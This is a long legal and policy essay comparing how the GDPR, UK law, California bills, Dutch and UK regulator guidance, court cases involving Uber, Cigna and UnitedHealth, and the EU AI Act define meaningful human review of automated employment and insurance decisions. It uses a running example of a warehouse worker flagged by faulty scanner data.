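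Earlier versions of the bill, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), set a stronger rule that would have required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The amended wording lets an employer corroborate a machine's conclusion with the machine's own data. The worker's best argument is now that a score which ignores broken equipment is "incomplete, or misleading". That argument should succeed if the reviewer finds out about the scanner, but the law doesn't clearly require him to look for it. "Corroborate" is also a poor choice of verb, since it directs him to look for support for the dismissal rather than ask whether it is right.

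Other protections are stronger. The employer must notify the dismissed worker in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The notice must also tell her whom she can contact. An employer that skipped the review would have to make a false statement in writing or also break the notice rule. The worker can also request a meaningful description of her own data that the system used.

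### Why the 2025 bill failed

SB 947 is the narrower successor to SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which the legislature passed in 2025 and Newsom vetoed. SB 7 would have prohibited employers from relying solely on automated systems for many decisions, including hiring, performance evaluations and pay rises, according to CHRO Association's *California Passes Law Restricting Use of AI*. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that the enrolled bill covered independent contractors as well as employees, and would have required employers to give written notice before using a system for employment-related decisions.

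Newsom's veto message described the advance notice as overly burdensome, according to *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026), by the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips. Employers' dislike of it is understandable. It covered so many kinds of decision that a firm might have had to notify its whole workforce about a tool that helps with pay reviews, even if the tool had never harmed anyone.

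SB 947 initially required notice only after the event, and legislators then narrowed it further. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 947* (2026), still warned that relying on these systems for life-changing decisions can be hazardous without proper safeguards. The final version no longer covers contractors, bans predicting workers' behaviour for use in employment decisions, or includes a right to a copy of the last twelve months of data. An earlier version would also have let workers sue for damages, but the final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

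The law still covers the packer after these cuts because she is an employee. It doesn't cover a self-employed delivery driver who loses access to an app because of a low rating, though the bill did until the late amendments. He needs protection from a person carelessly approving an AI's decision at least as much as she does.

### Decisions reserved for a licensed professional

The rules are stricter in health care. California's SB 1120, enacted in 2024 and in force since January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that use software to review whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That decision must be made "only by a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional" who is competent in the clinical issues involved. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the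 patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. AB 1979, a 2026 California health care measure, also calls for a licensed professional's judgement.

SB 1120 specifies who must decide and what that person must consider, so an insurer cannot satisfy the law by showing that software was only one factor in a refusal. The ban sensibly covers refusals, delays and changes but not approvals, so software can still approve a routine scan in seconds.

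SB 1120 does not apply to warehouses. If it did, the manager would have broken it, because no one with relevant expertise considered the worker's circumstances. The rule would be hard to copy into employment law, though, because managers have no licence to lose and answer to no professional body. An insurer could also still give a licensed doctor hundreds of refusals a day, leaving her so little time that she might approve them much as the warehouse manager did.

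### The warehouse worker under each rule

| Rule | Operative words | Does the manager's click avoid the rule? | Result for the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Yes on a literal reading; no if a token human doesn't count | If covered, prohibited unless one of three exceptions applies |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "no meaningful human involvement" | No | Allowed with safeguards; stricter conditions if the score uses health data |
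| California privacy regulations (from 1 January 2027) | "replace … or substantially replace" | No, because he analysed nothing beyond the score | Allowed, if the employer complies with the regulations |
| SB 947, sole reliance (from 1 July 2027) | "rely solely" | Arguably | Unlawful if the click counts for nothing |
| SB 947, primary reliance (from 1 July 2027) | "primarily relies" | No | Unlawful, because nobody corroborated the score |
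| SB 1120 | "only by a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional" | The rule doesn't cover employment | A similar click on a refusal of treatment would be unlawful |

The definition that most easily covers a dismissal a person merely clicked to approve doesn't always protect the worker best. The UK's definition leaves the employer little room to argue that the click counts as human involvement, yet the employer may still go ahead with the dismissal. Under the GDPR, the employer has a better argument that the decision wasn't solely automated, but faces a prohibition if that argument fails. Anyone comparing these laws needs to consider both the definition and what the law requires once a decision meets it.

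### The trouble with "solely" and "primarily"

A rule on "solely" automated decisions, read literally, rewards a business for adding a person who does nothing. Suppose the warehouse company dismisses 300 people a year and a manager approves each dismissal with a click that takes five seconds. The clicks would take 25 minutes a year and could put every dismissal outside the rule. Reviewing each case properly for an hour would take 300 hours and might save some workers' jobs, but the company would be no better off under the rule. The clicks would also leave the workers worse off in one respect, because they would now be told that a manager had decided.

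"Primarily" removes that incentive, because a score can still be the main reason for a decision when a token human is involved. But SB 947 doesn't define the word, although it defines "ADS output", "employer" and several other terms. Fisher Phillips' earlier note, *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, criticized the 2025 bill for giving no clear guidance on where "solely" becomes "primarily". As the packer's case shows, an employer that does nothing is in breach on either side of that line. The line between primary reliance and something less matters much more, because the duty to corroborate disappears below it.

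Suppose that when the worker complains, the manager remembers that she was also late twice in October. He says her lateness mattered more to him than her score. He may honestly believe this, and there is no way to measure how much each one mattered. It would be more useful to look at how the company treated other workers, which the employer's records can show. If it kept everyone who was late twice but packed at a normal rate, lateness can't have been the main reason for dismissing her. This kind of comparison is evidence, but it doesn't define "primarily", since a score could decide the outcome in a case where other things mattered more.

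SB 947 makes the employer produce that evidence. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. This does much to solve the problem of proof, but the clause appears to contain a drafting error. It first refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", where the rest of the law has "disciplinary or termination". "Deactivation" seems to be left over from the versions that covered contractors. Some employer will probably argue that the burden of proof doesn't shift for a dismissal that wasn't disciplinary, but the argument is weak because the same sentence ends by mentioning termination.

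The notice rule also lets the employer judge for itself whether it relied primarily on the system and therefore owes the worker a notice. If it decides that the score was a minor factor, she receives no notice and may never learn that there was a score. She then has no reason to complain to the Labor Commissioner, and the burden of proof never shifts. A duty to disclose *any* use of a score in a dismissal would have closed this gap without requiring much of employers, since it would have applied to far fewer decisions than the notice that Newsom rejected.

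The penalty may be too small to outweigh the savings from skipping reviews. Suppose an employer dismisses 300 workers a year, and a proper review of each dismissal takes an hour of a manager's time, at $50 an hour. The reviews would cost $15,000 a year. Skipping them would cost $150,000 in penalties if the state found every case and counted each as one violation. With these invented but plausible figures, an employer that cares only about money would review the dismissals only if it expected the state to catch more than one in ten.

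Defining what the human must do seems better than measuring what the machine did. California's privacy regulations and the UK's Article 22A both do this, California's in more detail. A business can record which files a reviewer opened, how long she spent on them and what she changed, but not how much a score influenced her. Someone must still decide how much involvement is enough, which regulators have tried to do.

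Even a perfect threshold would leave some people outside it. LOTI points out that in British law, human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also a duty under data protection law. Other rules still require review and transparency for many automated processes that fall outside Article 22, so an employer that escapes one threshold shouldn't assume it can let the software decide.

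### What the EU may do to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of the cases in which a business may take them. The three exceptions would remain, but the one for contracts would change so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

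This would help the warehouse company, whose weakest point at present is that it has a manager who could judge the case himself. Under the Commission's text, that would no longer count against it, and the company could argue that automated dismissals are necessary to perform its employment contracts, given how it has organised the work. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy officer at the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), argued more generally that if necessity depends on how a service is designed, a business can justify automation simply because its business model relies on it. The Commission's defenders can fairly answer that the current test is uncertain, and that an online lender shouldn't have to hire staff to approve small loans merely because it could. That argument is good for small loans but much weaker for dismissals, and the proposed wording doesn't distinguish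 between them.

The member states were unenthusiastic. On 20 February 2026 the Council of the European Union, which represents their governments, circulated a first draft of its position, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The German outlet Netzpolitik reported in *Datenschutz-Reform* that the draft deleted the Commission's change on automated decisions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) also concluded that the change had been deleted, and welcomed the deletion.

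The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. Neither Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) nor the summary by SCL, a British society for technology law, lists a change to Article 22 in the mandate. This is consistent with the February draft, but it does not prove that the Commission's change has been dropped. Accounts of the mandate conflict even on more prominent matters. Lewis Silkin reports that it keeps the current definition of personal data, while The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the member states want to narrow it. A business affected by Article 22 should check the mandate's own wording.

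The European Parliament had not adopted a position by 10 November, when Lewis Silkin published its note. In June, a joint draft report from Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Negotiations with the Council can begin only after Parliament votes, and EU leaders hope to finish all the simplification packages by the end of 2027. Until then, the current Article 22 applies.

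The Commission's text would keep the word "solely" without defining it. Even if the text became law unchanged, the warehouse company would need the new contract exception only if Article 22 still applied to the dismissal despite the manager's click.

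## What makes human involvement meaningful

The warehouse manager's click would not count as meaningful involvement under British law, and it probably shouldn't count under the GDPR either. Suppose he had done the job well. On Friday afternoon he finds the packer's name on the list and sees in her packing data that her rate fell suddenly three weeks ago. He finds in the equipment log that the scanner at her bench has failed eleven times since then, and the shift supervisor confirms this when he asks. He rejects the recommendation, and she keeps her job.

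For human review of an AI's score to be meaningful when an employee's job is at stake, the reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, the competence to judge the score, information beyond the score, enough time, and freedom from pressure to agree. The reviewer must also use these powers. If any one of these six conditions is missing, the employee can lose her job even if the other five are met.

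### The six conditions, one at a time

Suppose the manager investigates just as carefully, but his screen offers only "approve" and "approve with comment". He describes the broken scanner in a comment, but the dismissal letter still goes out at five o'clock, because only head office can cancel it and nobody there reads the comments before Monday. He lacks the authority to stop the dismissal. A "reject" button would give him only part of that authority if approving a dismissal took one click and rejecting it took two directors' signatures.

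A manager with full authority may not understand the score. This manager believes the software measures how fast people work, but it counts only the parcels that the scanner registers. He sees the failures in the equipment log and moves on because he doesn't connect them with the worker's score. He needs knowledge of this particular system, which neither twenty years of running warehouses nor a general course on AI would give him.

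Now suppose he understands the score perfectly but can't open the equipment log, which belongs to the maintenance department, and the supervisor has gone home. The packing data show that her rate fell but not why, so studying them longer would only make him more certain that the count was right.

Of the conditions for meaningful human involvement, enough time is the easiest to remove without anyone noticing. If a manager has an hour to review forty names before the letters go out, he has ninety seconds for each, but searching the log takes ten minutes. He can investigate six cases properly and ignore the other thirty-four, or glance at all forty. He can't know in advance which six deserve the attention.

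A manager might have a whole afternoon to review a dismissal that software recommended, find the fault in it and approve it anyway, because the company ranks its managers by how often they follow the software and those at the bottom lost their bonuses last quarter. He has the authority to refuse, but using it would put his bonus at risk.

Suppose a reviewer can reject an AI's recommendations, understands its scores, has the log open in another window, and faces no pressure to decide either way. His employer could truthfully claim to have given him everything a reviewer needs. But because the last fifty recommendations were right, he approves the fifty-first without looking. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output automation bias, and they have studied it in many experiments.

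An employer can provide the first five conditions but can only encourage the sixth. It has to provide the five together, because improving one can weaken another. For example, if an employer adds the equipment log to the manager's screen without shortening his list, he has more to read and less time to consider each item on the list.

### The EU guidelines and the "token gesture"

The oldest official test under the GDPR is in guidelines known as WP251. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU privacy regulators later replaced by the European Data Protection Board, adopted the guidelines in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. The Board endorsed them on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

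The Working Party wanted meaningful oversight, "rather than just a token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* adds that the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person supplies. The Working Party also foresaw that businesses might fabricate human involvement. In its example, described in IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles, and Article 22 still applies to the business.

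The guidelines' passage on human involvement covers a reviewer's authority, competence and information, and its warning about token gestures covers whether she actually uses them. It leaves out time and pressure. A business could read the passage, appoint a senior, well-trained reviewer with access to every file, and then send her four hundred files a day. Her reviews would presumably become token gestures, but the guidelines contain no warning about this for a business setting her workload.

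The guidelines are also the regulators' interpretation of the law and don't bind a court. Still, most later attempts to define meaningful human involvement, including the Dutch and British ones, have started from them.

### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch data protection authority set out to turn the principle into something organisations could put into practice. It opened a month-long consultation on 6 March 2025, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reported. The draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on existing guidelines, scientific literature, some court decisions and the experience of the authority's staff. The staff also discussed it with other European regulators. The draft also quotes a complaint that court precedents are scarce.

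The authority published the final version in July 2025. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced it as practical help for organisations that use algorithms to evaluate loan applications or review job applications. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises what it asks for:

- Reviewers consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use, and know enough about AI to do so.
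- The interface presents data in context and helps to prevent automation bias.
- The review comes at a suitable point in the process, with a manageable workload and genuine authority to override, meaning to depart from what the system recommended.
- The organisation has written policies, trains its reviewers and monitors the results, including how often they override.

The manager who has an hour to review forty names would have a much better complaint under this guidance than under WP251, because this guidance treats his workload as part of the test. It also makes his employer responsible for the design of his screen, so a "reject" button hidden two menus deep would be a defect in the review no matter how conscientious he was.

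According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the Dutch authority stated in its draft that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must also use it when warranted. A reviewer who could overrule the algorithm but never did, even when its output was plainly wrong, would not meet this standard.

Like WP251, the guidance is not law, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has begun to rely on it. The authority cites the guidance in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, its letter explaining to the Dutch tax administration what it expects from a plan on automated risk selection.

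### The British guidance

In the United Kingdom the test has more legal weight, because Parliament put the words "meaningful human involvement" into the statute. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on them on 31 March 2026. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (the letters stand for automated decision-making), human involvement is meaningful if the reviewer:

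1. assesses the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
2. is able to influence the outcome;
3. has the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
4. has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
5. takes into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either. The business should keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

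The ICO's list is strong on authority and competence but weaker on information. Its fifth criterion directs the reviewer to the data behind the decision, which for the packer means the parcel count and not the equipment log. The Dutch guidance would direct the manager to look beyond that data, and so would California's three-part definition, which includes other relevant information. A 2019 ICO post also told reviewers to consider all available input data and "other additional factors". The ICO describes its new criteria as non-exhaustive, so it may not have intended a narrower test, but it could easily restore the older wording.

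One of the ICO's examples has the same weakness. An employer's clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO presents this as meaningful involvement, but that depends on what the manager's review consisted of, which the example doesn't specify. Her involvement was meaningful if she asked the employee why he was late and learned that the clock runs ten minutes fast. If she just counted the flags and confirmed that there were five, she only repeated what the system had done.

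The five criteria also omit workload and pressure, although a reviewer with no time would struggle to assess a decision properly. An employer designing a review would do well to add both to the criteria.

Businesses can't treat this text as settled. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO had promised final guidance for the summer and that a statutory code of practice was not expected to take effect until 2027. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming. The code will matter more than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant proceedings.

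### Uber's and Ola's drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether a review that Uber described as genuine really was. Uber, whose European headquarters are in the Netherlands, had told some drivers that it was deactivating their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. The drivers could no longer work through its app and lost a good deal of income, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the case.

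Uber argued that specialist staff in Kraków had investigated before anyone lost an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal rejected it, finding that the staff's part in the decisions had been little more than symbolic. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports the court's conclusion that Uber had based the decisions solely on automated processing. A company can therefore employ people to review its decisions and still have a court find that they were solely automated.

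Uber deactivated the drivers before they had a chance to give their side. Judged by the six conditions, the review lacked information. Software might flag a driver because his phone's position jumps about, which could mean that he is faking trips or that he has a cheap phone. An employee in another country who looks only at the same position data can't tell which, but calling the driver might settle it.

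The drivers in these cases mainly wanted information about how Uber had reached its decisions. Two related judgments on the same day also concerned access to data. One dealt with Uber's systems for matching drivers with passengers and setting prices. In the other, drivers for Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, had asked for their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and data on how the company allocated journeys, as WageIndicator explains. Across the three judgments, the court treated several of these processes as automated decisions in their own right, including the calculation of fraud probability scores. A company that adds a human reviewer only when it deactivates an account may therefore leave earlier automated decisions unreviewed.

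In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to carry out the April ruling, plus €4,000 for each day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The Dutch authority reached a harsher conclusion about other deactivations. On 21 August 2026, after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, it fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions taken between 2018 and 2022. Uber had blocked drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. If that is right, the authority did not need to decide whether any human involvement was meaningful.

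Uber has appealed the regulator's fine, PPC Land reports. In Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*, a spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. That may be true now, and the regulator accepts that the conduct has stopped. But to win on this point, Uber would have to show that people reviewed the decisions at the time.

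### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Uber's reviewers lacked information, while the doctors reviewing claims at Cigna, a large American health insurer, seem to have mainly lacked time. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on each claim with the diagnoses for which the company considers it acceptable. When they don't match, a company doctor signs the refusal.

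According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that they submitted refusals in batches of fifty without opening the patients' files.

The doctors were licensed, presumably competent, and entitled to say no. If the figure is right, none of this helped the patients, because nobody can read a name and a diagnosis in 1.2 seconds, let alone judge whether the treatment was necessary. Some claims may have been reviewed carefully, but 1.2 seconds is an average, so there can't have been many. Spending ten minutes on just one claim in a thousand would have taken half of the 100 hours.

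Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is simple sorting technology, not AI, and that nobody goes without care because these reviews take place after treatment. Patients have already had the treatment under review, but one who receives an unexpected bill may well hesitate to get the next test. Whether PxDx counts as AI makes no difference to whether the doctors' involvement was meaningful, because a doctor who signs whatever a simple list produces has reviewed it no better than one who signs the output of a neural network.

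The 1.2-second figure comes from journalists' reporting on company documents. Patients then sued Cigna in a federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They argue that their plans promised a medical director would judge medical necessity, and that signing a batch of refusals did not keep that promise. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed. The ruling didn't establish how Cigna's doctors worked, because at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

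### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The allegations against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, are mostly about pressure. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how many days of nursing or rehabilitation a patient would need after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with many earlier patients. In November 2023 the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*), alleging that it used these estimates to cut off care that the patients' own doctors considered necessary.

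On the day the lawsuit was filed, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection. For a projected stay of twenty days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left the reviewer almost no room to disagree with the algorithm. If it applied to the average over a reviewer's caseload, she could give one patient an extra week only by taking a week away from others. Either way, a reviewer with formal authority to extend care would have had a strong reason not to use it.

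The families also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, because more than nine in ten appeals against refusals succeeded. But by the families' own account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients probably had stronger cases than the rest, so their success doesn't show that nine in ten of all refusals were wrong. It does suggest that the reviews before those refusals were poor, since whoever decided the appeals usually reached the opposite conclusion about the same patients.

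UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company describes the tool as a guide for staff, families and care providers, and maintains that the decisions follow the official Medicare criteria. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed, partly because the company had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the judge ruled on what the families had alleged, not on whether they had proved it.

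### Control without a reviewer

The tests so far all concern the person who examines the output. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead asked what it would take for people to control autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, which may act too quickly for anyone to review each action. They adapted an older theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that the person has made their own. They derived two conditions for human control from this theory.

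One condition for meaningful human involvement, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The warehouse software fails this condition before any manager looks at his list. The company has a reason to dismiss people who work slowly, but the software responds to scans, so it treats a packer with a faulty scanner as a slow worker. A good manager can correct this for one packer, but connecting the equipment log to the score would correct it for everyone, including packers with careless managers.

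The other condition is tracing. It must be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who can understand both what the system does and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In the warehouse, the engineer knows how the score works but may not know that managers dismiss people because of it, while the manager who dismisses them doesn't know how the score works. Regulators ask whether the reviewer is competent, but the tracing condition can be met by anyone involved in the system's design or use, and nobody in this company would meet it.

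This is a useful addition to the regulators' lists because it shows that a business can't make up for bad design by hiring reviewers. But it can't replace the lists. An engineer could satisfy the tracing condition, but the ICO's draft expressly excludes design work from meaningful involvement. The packer is also entitled to ask for someone who considered *her* case, which no engineer did.

It is also difficult to say whose reasons a system should track. Software that refuses expensive care may respond very well to the insurer's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for moral reasons, which rules out mere greed, but an insurer that wants to keep premiums affordable has a moral reason too. Their theory doesn't settle how to weigh that reason against one patient's need for another week of rehabilitation.

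### The reviewer's self-control and intentions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that to do this effectively, the individual reviewer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable epistemic access to the situation (she can find out and understand what matters), self-control, and intentions that fit her role.

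Causal power is close to authority but more practical. A manager whose contract lets him reject dismissals has authority, but he has no causal power if the dismissal letters went out an hour before he opened the list. It makes sense for epistemic access to combine competence with information, because a manager who misunderstands the score fails in much the same way as one who can't open the log.

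Self-control, the ability to act on one's own judgement, covers some failures that the regulators' lists describe only indirectly. For example, a reviewer who has ten minutes for every file may still be too tired to think by the fortieth. The phrase "manageable workloads" in the Dutch guidance partly addresses this, but a business could easily take it to mean minutes per file and overlook hours without a break.

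Intentions are the most valuable addition to the six conditions, because a reviewer can meet all six and still use them badly. Suppose the warehouse manager dislikes the packer. He has the time, the log and the authority, and nobody is pressing him. He finds the broken scanner and understands how it affected her score, but approves the dismissal because he has wanted her gone since the spring. The packer would have been better off with a simple fault check and no manager, yet his involvement was meaningful for the purposes of Article 22A because he, rather than the software, made the decision.

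Human involvement can therefore be meaningful without being effective. It is meaningful if a person really made the decision, and effective if that person's involvement protects anyone. A data protection law that tests only whether involvement is meaningful has to leave this manager to employment law. An employer with a duty to protect the public, or its own workers, should also check whether the involvement is effective.

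A manager who thinks his task is to clear the list by five o'clock has the wrong intention for a reviewer, even if he bears no malice, and he probably got it from his employer. Telling him to look for mistakes would be an easy improvement, but checking that he does is much harder.

### Why the concept resists a rule

It is hard for a statute to state exactly how much human involvement is enough, partly because most of the conditions come in degrees. A manager may be able to refuse on his own authority, or may need one signature or two. He may understand the score roughly or well. The time needed for a meaningful review also varies with the case. Ninety seconds is plenty for checking whether a tenant's payment arrived, but far too little for deciding whether a driver committed fraud.

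A legislator could set a minimum review time, such as five minutes for every dismissal. That would rule out anything like the practice reported at Cigna, but it would waste time on easy cases, and reviewers could comply by leaving each file open for five minutes while they did something else. Minimum standards are probably worth having to prevent the worst abuses, although a business could meet them and still review decisions poorly. For instance, a regulator might forbid reviewers from approving serious decisions in batches, or require that rejecting a recommendation take no more steps than accepting it.

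The other obstacle is that a business can document the conditions without meeting them. The warehouse company could produce a certificate for the manager's training, a written policy saying he is free to reject the AI's recommendations, and a computer record showing that he had the packer's file open for four minutes. All three could be accurate even if he approved her dismissal because the last fifty recommendations were right. The record looks the same whether he thought carefully or approved out of habit, so an inspector has to look at a series of decisions, including how often reviewers changed the outcome and whether they were right to.

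Businesses' reports about themselves are even less reliable. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the draft impact assessment for the British guidance, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. Cigna could have said the same as the 84%, since by ProPublica's account a doctor signed every refusal. The ICO also notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", which keeps those systems out of the figures on automated decisions.

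The ICO was less reassured about recruitment. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*, it concluded that employers needed a greater range of safeguards than its evidence suggested they had. Some of those employers may sincerely believe that a recruiter makes the decisions because she has a login and can reject applicants, without having checked when she last disagreed with the software.

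## Review before the decision, supervision of the system, and appeal afterwards

The manager who found the broken scanner saved the packer's job because he reviewed her case before the dismissal letters went out. Someone else at the company could have found the fault by monitoring the software across the whole warehouse, or by looking into the packer's complaint a week later. A business can put people in any of these positions, but they aren't interchangeable, because each person knows things the others don't.

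### What a person in each position can prevent

A manager who approves each dismissal can stop even the first wrong one before it hurts anybody. But he sees only one worker at a time. If the software recommends dismissing older packers twice as often as younger ones, each file may look reasonable, and he would notice the difference only if he counted the recommendations by age. Approval also delays every decision, including the correct ones. The delay matters little for a dismissal, but it matters a great deal when a bank needs to block a stolen card.

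A supervisor watches the system's totals as it runs. Suppose the software recommends nine dismissals in a month, and seven are for people who work at the same row of benches. She would suspect the scanners, and she could switch off the score for that row until someone repaired them. But the score has to go wrong for several people before she can see a pattern, and some of them may have lost their jobs by then. She will also miss an error that happens only once, such as the software confusing the packer with a colleague of the same name, because the totals will look normal.

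An appeal lets the packer herself explain that her scanner keeps failing and that she reported it twice. Perhaps nobody else in the company has connected those facts. But she is out of work while she waits for an answer, and a colleague who lost his job for the same reason gains nothing unless he appeals too.

### Supervision under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about supervision. It applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and education. The warehouse software would be high-risk too, because it evaluates workers and recommends dismissing them.

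According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Developers can build safeguards into the system, identify some for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The safeguards must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

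The developer must also supply the system in a form that enables the supervisor, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
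5. intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each output. An employer's software could reject job applicants while a supervisor monitored only the totals, and this arrangement might well satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR could still prohibit those rejections, so a business that relies only on the AI Act for rules on human involvement could break the law.

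The legislators required review before the decision for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception is hard to like, since those are the settings where a mistaken match can get someone arrested or deported.

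Statutes rarely name automation bias, and it was right to name it here. But the duty is weak. The supervisor has to be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, and a developer could argue that a paragraph in the manual achieves this. A manager can know that people trust machines too much and still not know which recommendations are wrong. The duty also falls on the developer, although the deployer decides how many files the manager must clear in a day.

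Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance firm's guide, summarises the main one as assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The article also requires that they have "the necessary support". It doesn't mention time or freedom from pressure, though a supervisor with four hundred files a day could reasonably complain that she lacks support. The deployer must also monitor the system in line with the developer's instructions, and suspend its use if the deployer has reason to think it presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

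Businesses don't have to comply with any of this yet. Unlike the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act became law in July 2026, and it postponed the rules on high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so workers who could be dismissed because of a score will wait sixteen months longer for this protection.

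Developers will need more detail than Article 14 provides. The Act directs the Commission to write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took on a technical standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

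Inspectors have no obvious way to check any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the warehouse software has a stop button, but somebody has to watch supervisors work to find out whether they press it when they should.

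### The right to object

Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies when a business makes an automated decision because a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. The business must then give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the business relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

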